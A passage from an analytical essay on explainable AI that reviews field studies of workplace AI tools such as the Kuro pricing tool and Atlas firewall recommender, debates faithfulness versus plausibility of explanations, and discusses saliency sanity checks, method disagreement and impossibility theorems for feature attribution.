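Interviewees also ranked the 4W (who did what, when and why). "What" came first, with a mean rank of 1.90, followed closely by "why" at 1.97, then "who" at 3.03 and "when" at 3.10. The "what" includes whether the client bought, which is some evidence about the model, and interviewees used it that way. One designer called the past cases a "reality check" that showed her the AI wasn't perfect. A developer could supply much of this by publishing the model's track record, without anyone's name or comments.

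Other information, such as a client's loyalty to a rival supplier, could only come from people. Interviewees also reasoned by analogy with past cases. One seller noticed that a colleague had gone below the recommended price in different circumstances, and decided that the current client was growing and could pay more.

Some of what interviewees wanted had little to do with whether the AI was right. Several said that the director's discount gave them permission to offer one too. A senior security analyst said that knowing one other person had acted similarly "distributes the risk", because someone else could also be blamed. No explanation of a model can meet this need. But an analyst who feels safer because a colleague did the same is not necessarily more likely to be right.

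### Kuro: from 10% to 87%

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when two companies added the 4W to tools that their staff were avoiding. The first, a large technology company, had spent $5 million on a pricing tool, called Kuro in the paper. A typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro had a reported accuracy of 90%, and showed its three most important inputs and a confidence score beside each price. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and 2% of those found it useful.

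The company recruited one of the researchers to work on the problem. Over about a year, the researchers ran workshops with engineers, managers and designers, and interviewed sellers. Newer sellers regarded the tool as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than the tool. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and had to refer the change to someone more senior, and junior staff didn't know what changes were acceptable. Many sellers saw the technical staff as invaders who wanted to automate their jobs. The developers had also designed Kuro for one person to use at a time, although about five sellers typically served each client and walked over to each other's desks to discuss prices.

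The researchers first tried a shared spreadsheet. They asked sellers to record whether they had accepted each borderline recommendation and to give a reason no longer than a tweet. The sheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and sellers began adding "+1" to comments they found useful. Use of Kuro rose to 42%. The company then built the 4W into Kuro, and use rose to 87%.

The spreadsheet is the more persuasive step. It was a small change, and sellers had to leave their normal software to use it, so they presumably found it useful. Novelty and the attention that managers and researchers were paying to Kuro may each explain part of the rise, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much.

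Ehsan and colleagues also don't say exactly what counted as "engagement", so we don't know what the extra users did. A seller who opened Kuro to read her colleagues' comments and ignored the price might have counted. They give no figures for bids won or profit, which would have been better measures of whether sellers' decisions improved.

Greater use could even have made the prices worse, because some of the experienced sellers who ignored Kuro may have been right when they said they knew better. Suppose that the tool is right in 90% of cases and that everyone who uses it follows it. If sellers working without it are right in 80% of cases, raising its use from 10% to 87% increases the share of right decisions from 81% to about 89%. If they are right in 95% of cases, the same rise reduces the share from 94.5% to about 91%.

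One of the sellers' complaints supports algorithm-centred research. When shown a confidence score, a seller asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" This question is about the model, and Kuro's developers could have answered it by stating what the score measured and how often prices with that score had proved right. Nobody tested whether a better technical explanation would also have increased use.

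### Atlas and the analyst who lost her job

The second company, a cybersecurity firm that mostly served banks, had spent $10 million on a tool the researchers call Atlas. It recommended which firewall ports to close. Ports are openings for network traffic, and attackers can get in through ones that people forget to close. Atlas was reportedly 92% accurate, but fewer than 2% of the staff used it.

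After shadowing ten analysts for two weeks, the researchers heard the story of "Julie", who was fired for closing some ports on a recommendation from Atlas that turned out to be wrong. Her colleagues concluded that following Atlas could get them fired too. If Atlas is wrong 8% of the time and its errors are independent, an analyst who follows ten recommendations has a 57% chance of acting on at least one bad one, a risk few people would take to save some time at work.

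The company then made several changes at about the same time:

- Its developers put the 4W beside each of Atlas's explanations.
- Managers renegotiated the contract with the vendor so that less of the liability fell on analysts.
- The company revised its training and ran an educational campaign led by the analysts.
- The researchers told analysts about the model's limits and how often its data could be updated.

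Within a month, use had risen to 93%, and it averaged 94% over the next four months.

These figures can't show how much the 4W contributed, because changing who takes the blame might have been enough to raise use substantially. That would support the view that organisations affect how people treat an AI, but it wouldn't be evidence that people lacked information about their organisation. Julie's colleagues knew exactly how the company treated mistakes and needed that treatment to change.

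Some of what the analysts lacked was technical. One said that they "really didn't know what's going on" inside the system. According to Ehsan and colleagues, telling them what was and wasn't possible was enough to change how much they trusted Atlas. This information was about the model and its data, but no feature attribution would have contained it. The vendor kept the model secret, so even the company's own engineers couldn't answer some of the analysts' questions.

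### Child welfare and hospitals

The researchers who studied Kuro and Atlas were also trying to fix both, using a remedy that some of these researchers had proposed. Field studies by others are a useful check on their findings.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed child welfare workers about how they used such a score. Its influence depended partly on what the workers knew about a case beyond the model's data, pressure from their organisation, what they believed the tool could do, and whether it predicted what they were trying to decide. The score predicts outcomes over years, whereas a worker must judge whether a child is safe now. Workers therefore used knowledge from outside the model, but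 they also needed to understand the model's purpose.

A software fault in the same county's tool produced some of the best evidence that such knowledge can improve decisions. The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores on the screen with what they should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

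This finding is about decisions and, unlike the Kuro and Atlas figures, it separates right advice from wrong advice. The workers presumably noticed that a score didn't fit the caller's account or the family's records. If so, they used facts about the case, but the result doesn't show that they learned these from colleagues. The finding supports the claim that people need more than the model's output, but it doesn't support any particular way of providing the extra information.

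Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool at Duke University Hospital, shows how an organisation can make an opaque model usable. The tool estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nurses watch the scores and telephone the doctor in charge, who makes the diagnosis. *"The Human Body is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team won clinicians' support by involving them early, leaving decisions to their discretion and asking regularly for feedback. Some of the researchers helped build the tool, so they are partly reporting their own success. Their account suggests that clinicians may accept a model whose workings they can't see if they know the people involved with it.

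### People who wanted the model's reasons

Radiologists at another American hospital had the opposite experience. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three departments that used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department consistently used the results in its final judgments. Its radiologists were the only ones who worked out ways to relate the results to their own knowledge.

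These radiologists had colleagues and a shared professional culture, but they still didn't know why the AI's assessment differed from theirs. This counts against the view that people mainly need social information. It doesn't support the usual post hoc explanations either, because a radiologist needs reasons she can compare with what she sees in the scan, and many explanations don't provide any.

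Mental health clinicians in another of Ehsan and colleagues' cases wanted both kinds of information. They tried a prototype that inferred symptoms from patients' Facebook posts, with the patients' consent. Some doubted whether posts reflected a patient's actual life, and whether the AI could tell what someone had meant by a post. The clinicians also wanted to know how others on the treatment team had used the AI's findings. If a therapist saw signs that a patient was getting worse and the psychiatrist hadn't acted on them, the therapist might not know whether the psychiatrist had missed them or had a good reason to disregard them.

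In the IBM interviews, most of the user questions that designers reported were about the model, its data or its performance. So the evidence doesn't show that people's needs lie entirely outside the model. People who use AI at work want to know about the model and about what lies outside it, and they seem to notice whichever is missing.

### Developers and their users

Developers may not know what the people using their system want to know. Brandão, Carbonera and colleagues (2019), in *Mediation Challenges and Socio-Technical Gaps for Explainable Deep Learning Applications*, studied this at an industrial research laboratory. Fifteen experts answered a survey, and five completed the final exercise. They had to build a model to read handwritten votes on paper ballots, as a backup for their country's electronic voting system.

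Although all of them were voters, they didn't raise questions on their own such as what a misread ballot would mean to somebody. When the interviewer asked, they expected that other people would be available to explain the technology to its users. Brandão and colleagues blame the incentives in the experts' field more than personal indifference. Five people at one laboratory are too few to generalise from, and the study didn't examine whether users benefit when developers do think about them. But it makes it easier to understand how a company could spend $5 million on a pricing tool without noticing that its sellers work in teams.

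According to Ehsan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found that people in different roles who interpreted a model together did so partly to build trust in one another. An explanation can therefore be useful for colleagues to discuss, even if it would do little for someone reading it alone.

### How deep do existing explanations go?

Perhaps users turn to colleagues because the explanations they get are so shallow. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a review led by the psychologist Robert Hoffman, assessed how well explanations help people to make sense of an AI. It used a scale with seven levels:

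1. The features the AI looked at.
2. Examples it got right.
3. Examples it got wrong.
4. The rules or reasoning behind its decisions.
5. The reasons for its failures.
6. Tools for exploring what would change its output.
7. An exchange in which the user corrects the AI or its explanations, and both adapt.

The reviewers began with 165 articles and kept 33 that described a system and showed explanations it had generated. One article covered two systems, so they scored 34 systems. Each system got the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. A film recommender that showed how other people had rated a film scored 1, while a surgical tool that let doctors change a patient's details and see the effect scored 6. Many systems still offered only low-level explanations.

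Scoring the systems took some interpretation, and the first two raters agreed on only about half of them. The reviewers discussed their disagreements, added a third rater and refined the definitions until all three raters agreed on everything. That is a reasonable way to develop a scale, but the final agreement is weak evidence that other raters would give the same scores.

The reviewers based their scale on research about how people learn, then applied it by reading articles about the systems. They didn't measure whether anyone understood a level 7 system better than a level 1 system, so Afroogh and colleagues claim too much when they cite the review as demonstrating that the seventh level contributes most to users' understanding.

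The review also supports the social critique less than it might appear to. All seven levels describe ways to understand the AI, and none covers the user's colleagues or employer. A pricing tool could reach level 7 without showing a seller that her director sometimes sells below cost. If anything, the low scores suggest that researchers haven't yet tried very hard to explain the model itself. The review also cites interviews in which some users wanted "deep dives" into how an AI works and could follow them.

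The two approaches overlap at the third level. A record of a colleague rejecting a bad recommendation is an example of the AI getting something wrong, and it may include the reason. It could help a user see where the model fails even if she had no interest in her colleague.

Human-centred research can also consider only the individual user. In *Clarity in Complexity* (2025), Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe reviewed 114 papers and concluded that explainability arises from repeated exchanges between an AI and its users. They acknowledge that the surrounding context affects these exchanges but leave it out of their framework. Their view is much broader than one that treats explainability as a property of the model, but it would still leave out the sellers who walked over to each other's desks.

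### The costs of showing what colleagues did

A record of who overrode the AI, and why, is also a record of how employees behave. Interviewees liked the idea that auditors could trace a decision after an attack, but one warned that this would be bad for people in companies that "love to surveil" their staff. Both the benefit and the danger come from the same data, so a designer can't remove the danger without reducing the benefit. Atlas's analysts voted to show a colleague's years of experience instead of a name, but in a team of five that may still identify the colleague.

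Surveillance would also damage the record by making some comments false as well as vague. A seller who discounted a price because she needed one more sale to meet her quota may write that the client had budget problems. A new seller who read that plausible comment would then learn the wrong lesson.

Copying is another risk. If three sellers each have a 70% chance of judging a recommendation correctly and decide independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, all three will be right only 70% of the time, but a fourth seller who sees the record of their agreement may give it far more weight than it deserves. Votes such as the "+1" marks on Kuro's spreadsheet could make this worse if people vote after seeing how others have voted. Interviewees worried especially about following senior colleagues, and one who worked in human resources thought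 that groupthink would be more harmful in hiring than in sales.

Comments also go out of date. If a seller writes that the tool overprices work for banks, and the developers then retrain it and fix the problem, her comment will mislead people until somebody removes it or labels it with the model's version. A date helps only readers who know when the model changed. Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking changes to the model. They also raise the problem of comments that were never accurate or that reveal a client's confidential information.

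Three comments are easy to read, but Kuro's sellers wrote more than 400 in a week. At that rate, a company has to decide which ones each person sees, probably with an algorithm that picks similar cases. Users would then depend on a second system whose choices they may not understand. Some of the data scientists interviewed also wanted to train the AI on the comments. This might improve its recommendations, but colleagues' judgments would then influence both the recommendation and the comments beside it. A user could easily mistake agreement between the two for independent confirmation.

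None of these drawbacks shows that companies should keep colleagues' decisions private. Staff already tell each other about these decisions by message and in person, and that information can also be wrong, biased or out of date. Software keeps the information for longer and spreads it further, along with any mistakes in it.

### The trial that is missing

*In AI We Trust?* (2019) comes close to a controlled test. Participants rated written scenarios in which an AI helped make decisions, and the researchers varied the information available. Information about decisions made for other people had significant but small effects on all four measures of trust. Information about how developers trained and tested the model had a strong effect on ratings of trustworthiness and technical competence.

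That result favours information about the model, but it is only indirect evidence about the pricing tool. The participants weren't using the AI to do a job, and they learned about outcomes for other people rather than a colleague's reasons. They also rated their trust without making decisions that could be right or wrong. Even a completely mistaken comment from a colleague may make someone trust an AI more.

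A proper test would need a task in which the right answer eventually becomes clear. Security alerts would suit it better than prices, because an investigation can often establish whether an attack was real. The researchers could randomly assign whole teams to one of five groups, since colleagues in different groups would talk to each other. Each group would get the same recommendations, together with:

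- nothing else
- an explanation of the model
- the model's track record on similar alerts
- colleagues' decisions and reasons
- both colleagues' decisions and an explanation of the model

Liability rules and training would have to be the same for everyone. The researchers would record how often analysts followed right and wrong advice, not just how often they opened the tool. They should also include some alerts for which colleagues' past comments were misleading, because a real record would contain such comments.

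Such a study is difficult partly because accurate tools make few mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, the researchers would need about 350 wrong recommendations in each group. A tool that is right 90% of the time produces that many in about 3,500 recommendations, and the study would need even more because analysts on the same team tend to decide alike. This is a lot for a sales force, but a large security centre might manage it within a reasonable time. Companies that introduce a tool team by team could run a simpler version by choosing the order of the teams at random.

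If the analysts who see only the track record catch as many errors as those who read colleagues' reasons, then people mostly needed to know how well the model performs, which a developer can tell them without involving their colleagues. If reading colleagues' reasons leads to better decisions, especially on alerts where the model's inputs lacked the decisive fact, then critics of algorithm-centred explanation would have the evidence that neither the interviews nor the rise in Kuro's use can provide.

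## Should an explanation be judged by the model or by its reader?

A trial of that kind would test explanations by the decisions people make with them. Developers of explanation methods more often judge an explanation by whether it describes the model accurately. The same explanation can meet one standard and fail the other.

### Correct and convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For the classifier that learned to detect COVID-19 from lettering on chest X-rays, "This scan has the same lettering as other positive scans" is a faithful explanation, but no radiologist would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis. "There are hazy patches in both lungs" might well convince a radiologist, but it is a false explanation if the classifier relied on the lettering.

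*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation makes the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. By that definition, a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should often be implausible. The lettering explanation is useful because its implausibility warns the radiologist that something is wrong. A team that kept only the explanations its readers liked would lose that warning.

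Critics of algorithm-centred research want explanations that help people understand something or act well. They rarely defend plausibility for its own sake, because an explanation can convince people without helping them do either. But asking people whether an explanation seems clear is much easier than finding out whether they understood it, so a study with readers can easily end up measuring plausibility instead.

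### Scrambling the network

Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's performance gets worse. They may also try the explanation method on a readable model, or on artificial data, where they already know the correct explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much less demanding standard. They examined saliency maps, which are heat maps of pictures. If such a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it learns nothing from them about new images, so its maps should differ from those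 of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, but some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation, which works like plain gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map of a bird even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, had a mixed result. After several layers were scrambled, its map still showed the bird's outline, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the network, draws very similar pictures.

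The verdict on guided backpropagation has since become less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test, as did ordinary backpropagation. One possible reason is that a photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

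Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test only detects methods whose maps don't depend on the model. A map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would pass without describing the model correctly.

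### Six methods, one prediction

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they often met disagreements. They cared when two methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any of them cared whether the numbers matched, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

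Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Agreement on images depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

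Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. Suppose a simple model lowers an applicant's risk score by 2 points for every £1,000 of income and raises it by 1 point for every £1,000 of debt. Her income is £1,000 above average and her debts are £10,000 above average. A gradient ranks income first, because £1,000 of income changes the score more than £1,000 of debt. SHAP ranks debt first, because her above-average debts added 10 points and her above-average income took off only 2. Both rankings are correct, but she needs the first if she wants to know whether £1,000 more income or £1,000 less debt would lower her score more.

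But people who use these methods often don't know which question each one answers. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either gave an arbitrary rule for choosing, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to having none. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts that included it, which may reflect its reputation more than the cases.

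It is harder to excuse a method that gives different explanations for the same result. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that runs SHAP twice on the same applicant and model and gets two different sets of important inputs. SHAP usually estimates each input's credit from random samples, and the samples differed between the two runs. Using more samples reduces this problem but takes more computing time.

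*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed a more unusual remedy, training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This lets a developer set the amount of disagreement in advance, and it might be useful if it leads to simpler models. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a lender that adopted this remedy would be changing its model to suit its explanations.

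### What a credit of −10 leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can't answer certain questions reliably, however carefully someone computes them. Their theorem covers feature attributions with two properties:

- Completeness: the baseline (the average output) and the credits add up to the output, as Lundberg and Lee's first condition requires.
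- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, then each input gets the credit it would have had on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

Suppose a model that uses only income gives an applicant a 30% risk of default, and its average prediction is 40%. Completeness then fixes the credit for income at −10 points. A second income-only model with the same average could also give her 30%, and income would again get −10, even if another £1,000 would lower her risk in the first model and raise it in the second. So she can't tell from the credit whether earning more would lower her predicted risk.

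The general result concerns someone who wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case, say whether its output rises or falls with income, and who sees only the attribution. Let the specificity of her method be the chance that she correctly recognises the first behaviour, and let its sensitivity be the chance that she correctly recognises the second, each for the model that is hardest to judge. Then

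$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution guarantees better results than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's case and that the comparison data include values further away. It also assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near that case with many different behaviours elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized neural networks but not of linear models. The proof builds two models that behave differently near the case, then adjusts them far away from it until the two models' credits match.

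The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models of a broad kind. It doesn't show that SHAP values are false or that every reader of a SHAP chart is guessing, and real models might be easier to judge than the hardest ones. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They asked whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, questions they could answer correctly by running the model on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

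Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem covers inputs with many possible values, so it may not apply if each rule is either on or off. Even then, effects that cancel out can produce a Shapley value near zero.

Better software can't get around this, because the result applies to any method that has both properties, for the same range of models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly by running it many times. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of real sensitivities without false alarms. That is feasible for a credit model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs,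 so the approach would be hopeless for an X-ray, where every pixel is an input.

By their own standard, algorithm-centred researchers have a mixed record, though to their credit they found most of these failures themselves. Recent work mostly confirms that the difficulty remains. Martens and colleagues still treated unstable and unfaithful explanations as current problems in 2025, and a year later *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* developed separate tests of faithfulness for different types of explanation. More encouragingly, the 2026 experiment with predictors built from explanations suggests that attributions can carry a lot of information about a model, even if they don't answer every question people ask.

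### How often do researchers ask people?

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, point out that researchers give up realism when they choose an easier evaluation. The most realistic test would be to have sellers prepare real bids with SHAP charts. If people only rate the charts, researchers have to assume that those who like a chart will make better use of it. If nobody takes part, researchers compute a stand-in, such as the number of inputs on the chart, and have to assume that it reflects what people need.

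Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how often explainable AI research includes a study with people. With a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Only 253 of these also had terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They read these 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original total, reported some kind of human study.

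The true share is probably a good deal higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that mention their experiment only in the main text. It also looked for "human" or "user" followed by a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". The list left out "study", so an abstract containing "we conducted a user study with 40 participants" counted only if it also used one of the listed phrases. The total, meanwhile, is too high because it includes papers that use an explanation method but make no claim about readers.

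Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated their method with users. A fifth of Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers would be about 3,650, nearly 30 times as many as they found. The two groups counted different kinds of papers, so the figure for the whole field could be well below one in five. For papers that propose new methods at major conferences, though, Nauta and colleagues' estimate seems safer. One in five is still low for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people. A third of those 300 papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, which suggests that many developers skipped rigorous tests, with or without users.

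Other results from Suh and colleagues don't depend on the search terms. Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, 109 didn't include any. Some of these argued that their method was explainable by design. Others compared their explanations with labels people had written earlier, without showing the explanations to anyone.

The 128 human studies also varied in quality, which limits how much better counting would help. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, the main question was little more than "do you think this is explainable?", or participants compared the new explanation with one that had obvious grammatical or logical faults.

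### Pleasing and false

Defenders of algorithm-centred research can reply that asking people is a poor way to find out whether an explanation is true. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) describe a 1978 experiment in which a stranger asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was small, people gave way about as readily to an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as to a real one. Sokol and Vogt think explanations of AI can similarly make people believe they understand a system when they don't.

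Saliency maps carry the same risk. When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map could easily conclude that the network was relying on the right part of the image, although it had learned nothing useful about digits.

Some human-centred research has aimed to make explanations plausible. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Upol Ehsan describes how he and his colleagues trained a neural network on people's explanations so that it could explain a computer agent's actions as if a person had performed them. They compared the generated text with human text, then ran two studies of whether people found it plausible. They called the generated explanations rationales. A separate program supplies these rationales afterwards, and nothing in the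 method ensures that they match what the agent computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses this type of system, a text generator that learns from human explanations, as its example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it.

Large language models have made this approach easier. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. The researchers put these cues into the instructions for a language model, which wrote explanations of why a review was probably fake. A further 166 people compared these with a standard method that highlights influential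 words. The language model's explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

That is good evidence that people prefer explanations in terms they already use. Highlighted words are little help with fake reviews, because real and fake ones use similar vocabulary. However, these measures only cover how readers perceived the explanations, not whether the explanations were true of the classifier. If the classifier had picked up some quirk of punctuation, an explanation about missing personal detail might score just as well, and persuasiveness would then be an odd quality to want. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for this reason, and regards persuasion as a goal of the explainer rather than a merit of the explanation.

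### True and misleading

True explanations can also mislead people, which weakens the defenders' reply. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked to borrow much less. This is true of the model, but the lender deliberately leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. A faithfulness test that checked only what she was told would pass the explanation.

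An explanation can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. In *The Who in XAI* (2021), Ehsan and colleagues showed people three robots fetching supplies across dangerous ground. One robot justified its moves in ordinary language, one only announced them, and one displayed only the numerical values its program assigned to each possible move. Some participants had a background in AI and others didn't.

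Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, for different reasons. People with AI training tended to associate numbers with logical, precise reasoning, even when they couldn't tell what these particular numbers meant. People without it sometimes took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The numbers were about as faithful as an explanation can be, since they came straight from the program. But participants couldn't tell from them why one move was worth more than another, so they filled the gap with assumptions.

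Ehsan and Riedl generalise from this in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021). They distinguish deliberate tricks, such as the lender's selective explanation, from pitfalls, which are harmful effects of an explanation that designers neither intended nor foresaw. For example, a company might add figures to a dashboard purely to be open with its staff, but lead them to trust the system too much. They recommend designs that encourage people to question explanations, and more research on how different readers interpret the same explanation.

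The robot study measured perceptions among participants who had nothing at stake, so it can't show how often such misreadings lead to bad decisions at work. It does show that AI training doesn't protect people against them. Developers who judge an explanation by looking at it themselves may therefore be wrongly reassured by its mathematical form.

### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the technical and human sides of an explanation separately. A typical system has one part that extracts information from the model, such as the SHAP calculation, another that presents it, such as a chart, and perhaps a third that handles follow-up questions. Software engineers test components individually before they test the whole program, and Sokol and Vogt want researchers to do the same. Researchers would check computationally whether the extracted information is correct, then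 use user studies to find out whether the presentation works for its intended users.

The separation would make failures easier to diagnose. If sellers make no better decisions with a SHAP chart, a study of the whole system can't show whether the credits were wrong or the chart was confusing. The separation would also reveal explanations that are effective but incorrect, which would score well in a user study alone. In Sokol and Vogt's terms, these can do harm, whereas a correct but ineffective explanation is wasted effort.

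They also hope to reduce testing. A readable model is faithful by construction, so it would need testing only with people. A new algorithm for counterfactual explanations would need only technical tests, because researchers have already studied whether such explanations help people. The first claim is reasonable, but the second seems to conflict with Sokol and Vogt's own warning that results from user studies often don't carry over to another setting. An applicant may understand "with £45,000 you would have got the loan", but that is little reason to expect a nurse to understand a counterfactual about a patient's blood test.

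A more serious difficulty is that both parts can pass their tests while the explanation fails. This happened to the seller whose client asked why the price had gone up. The SHAP list was correct and the seller read it correctly, but it compared the price with the average rather than with last year's price. Because it answered a different question from the client's, only a test of the whole system with a real question would reveal the fault. Sokol and Vogt include such tests, but this example suggests that researchers should begin with them rather than leave them until last.

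One way to combine the two standards is to let the reader's question determine what an explanation must be faithful to, and then judge its truth only against the model. Sokol and Vogt mention maps of underground railways, which get the distances wrong but are excellent for planning a journey. Such a map is accurate about the order of the stations and the places to change trains, which is what passengers need from it. A map that put the stations in the wrong order would fail them, however clear they found it.

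### What each side would have to concede

If researchers adopted this combined standard, algorithm developers would have to stop describing a method as explainable in general. They would need to name the questions it answers and check that it answers them. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP often fails to answer questions about what would happen if an input changed. Developers would also need evidence from users to claim that a method helps users. A method intended only for debugging could avoid that last requirement, but the developers who debug with it are readers too, and Krishna and colleagues' study of data scientists shows that such readers can be confused.

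Human-centred researchers would have to stop treating satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding as evidence that an explanation is good. They could still use these ratings to find out whether people will put up with a design. To show that people understand a model, researchers would need to ask them questions with right answers, such as what the model would do if an applicant's debts were halved. They would also need to show that an explanation is true before recommending it, whether it is a SHAP chart or a seller's written reasons for rejecting a price.

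The second concession may be harder to accept, because it rules out a kind of study that is quick and usually gives encouraging results. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether the concession is necessary. Researchers could take a readable model, whose workings are known, and write true and false explanations of its outputs in the same style. They would then ask people to rate the explanations and to predict the model's output on new cases. If people reliably rated the true explanations higher, ratings could substitute for technical tests. If people rated the false ones just as highly but made worse predictions after reading them, researchers could not use ratings to judge whether an explanation is true.

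## Is information about people and organisations an explanation?

Suppose the pricing tool recommends $100, and a colleague noted last month that this client refuses anything above $90. A seller would be unwise to ignore the note, but the model never received it, so it can't be among the reasons the model recommended $100. A defender of algorithm-centred research can therefore accept that such notes improve decisions and still deny that they explain the AI.

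This disagreement is partly about the meaning of the word "explanation", but it has practical consequences. European law entitles some people to an explanation of decisions about them, and courts have had to work out what that explanation must cover and who must provide it.

### What a colleague's note explains

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question. By that definition the note can be an explanation, since a seller could cite it when her manager asks why she quoted $88. But the definition doesn't specify what the question must be about, so it doesn't show that the note explains the AI.

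In the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would have changed the outcome. If the colleague had written a different note, the model would still have recommended $100, but the seller might have quoted a different price. So the note explains the seller's quote but not the model's recommendation.

The objection is right about the note, but by the same test, some facts about people and organisations do explain a model's output. The invented model's recommendation rose from $85 to $100 because the seller's quota went up. If a manager raised the quota, that decision is part of the reason for the higher price. People's decisions can also affect a model through its training data. A lender has repayment records only for applicants its officers approved, so the officers' past choices influence what a model trained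 on those records learns.

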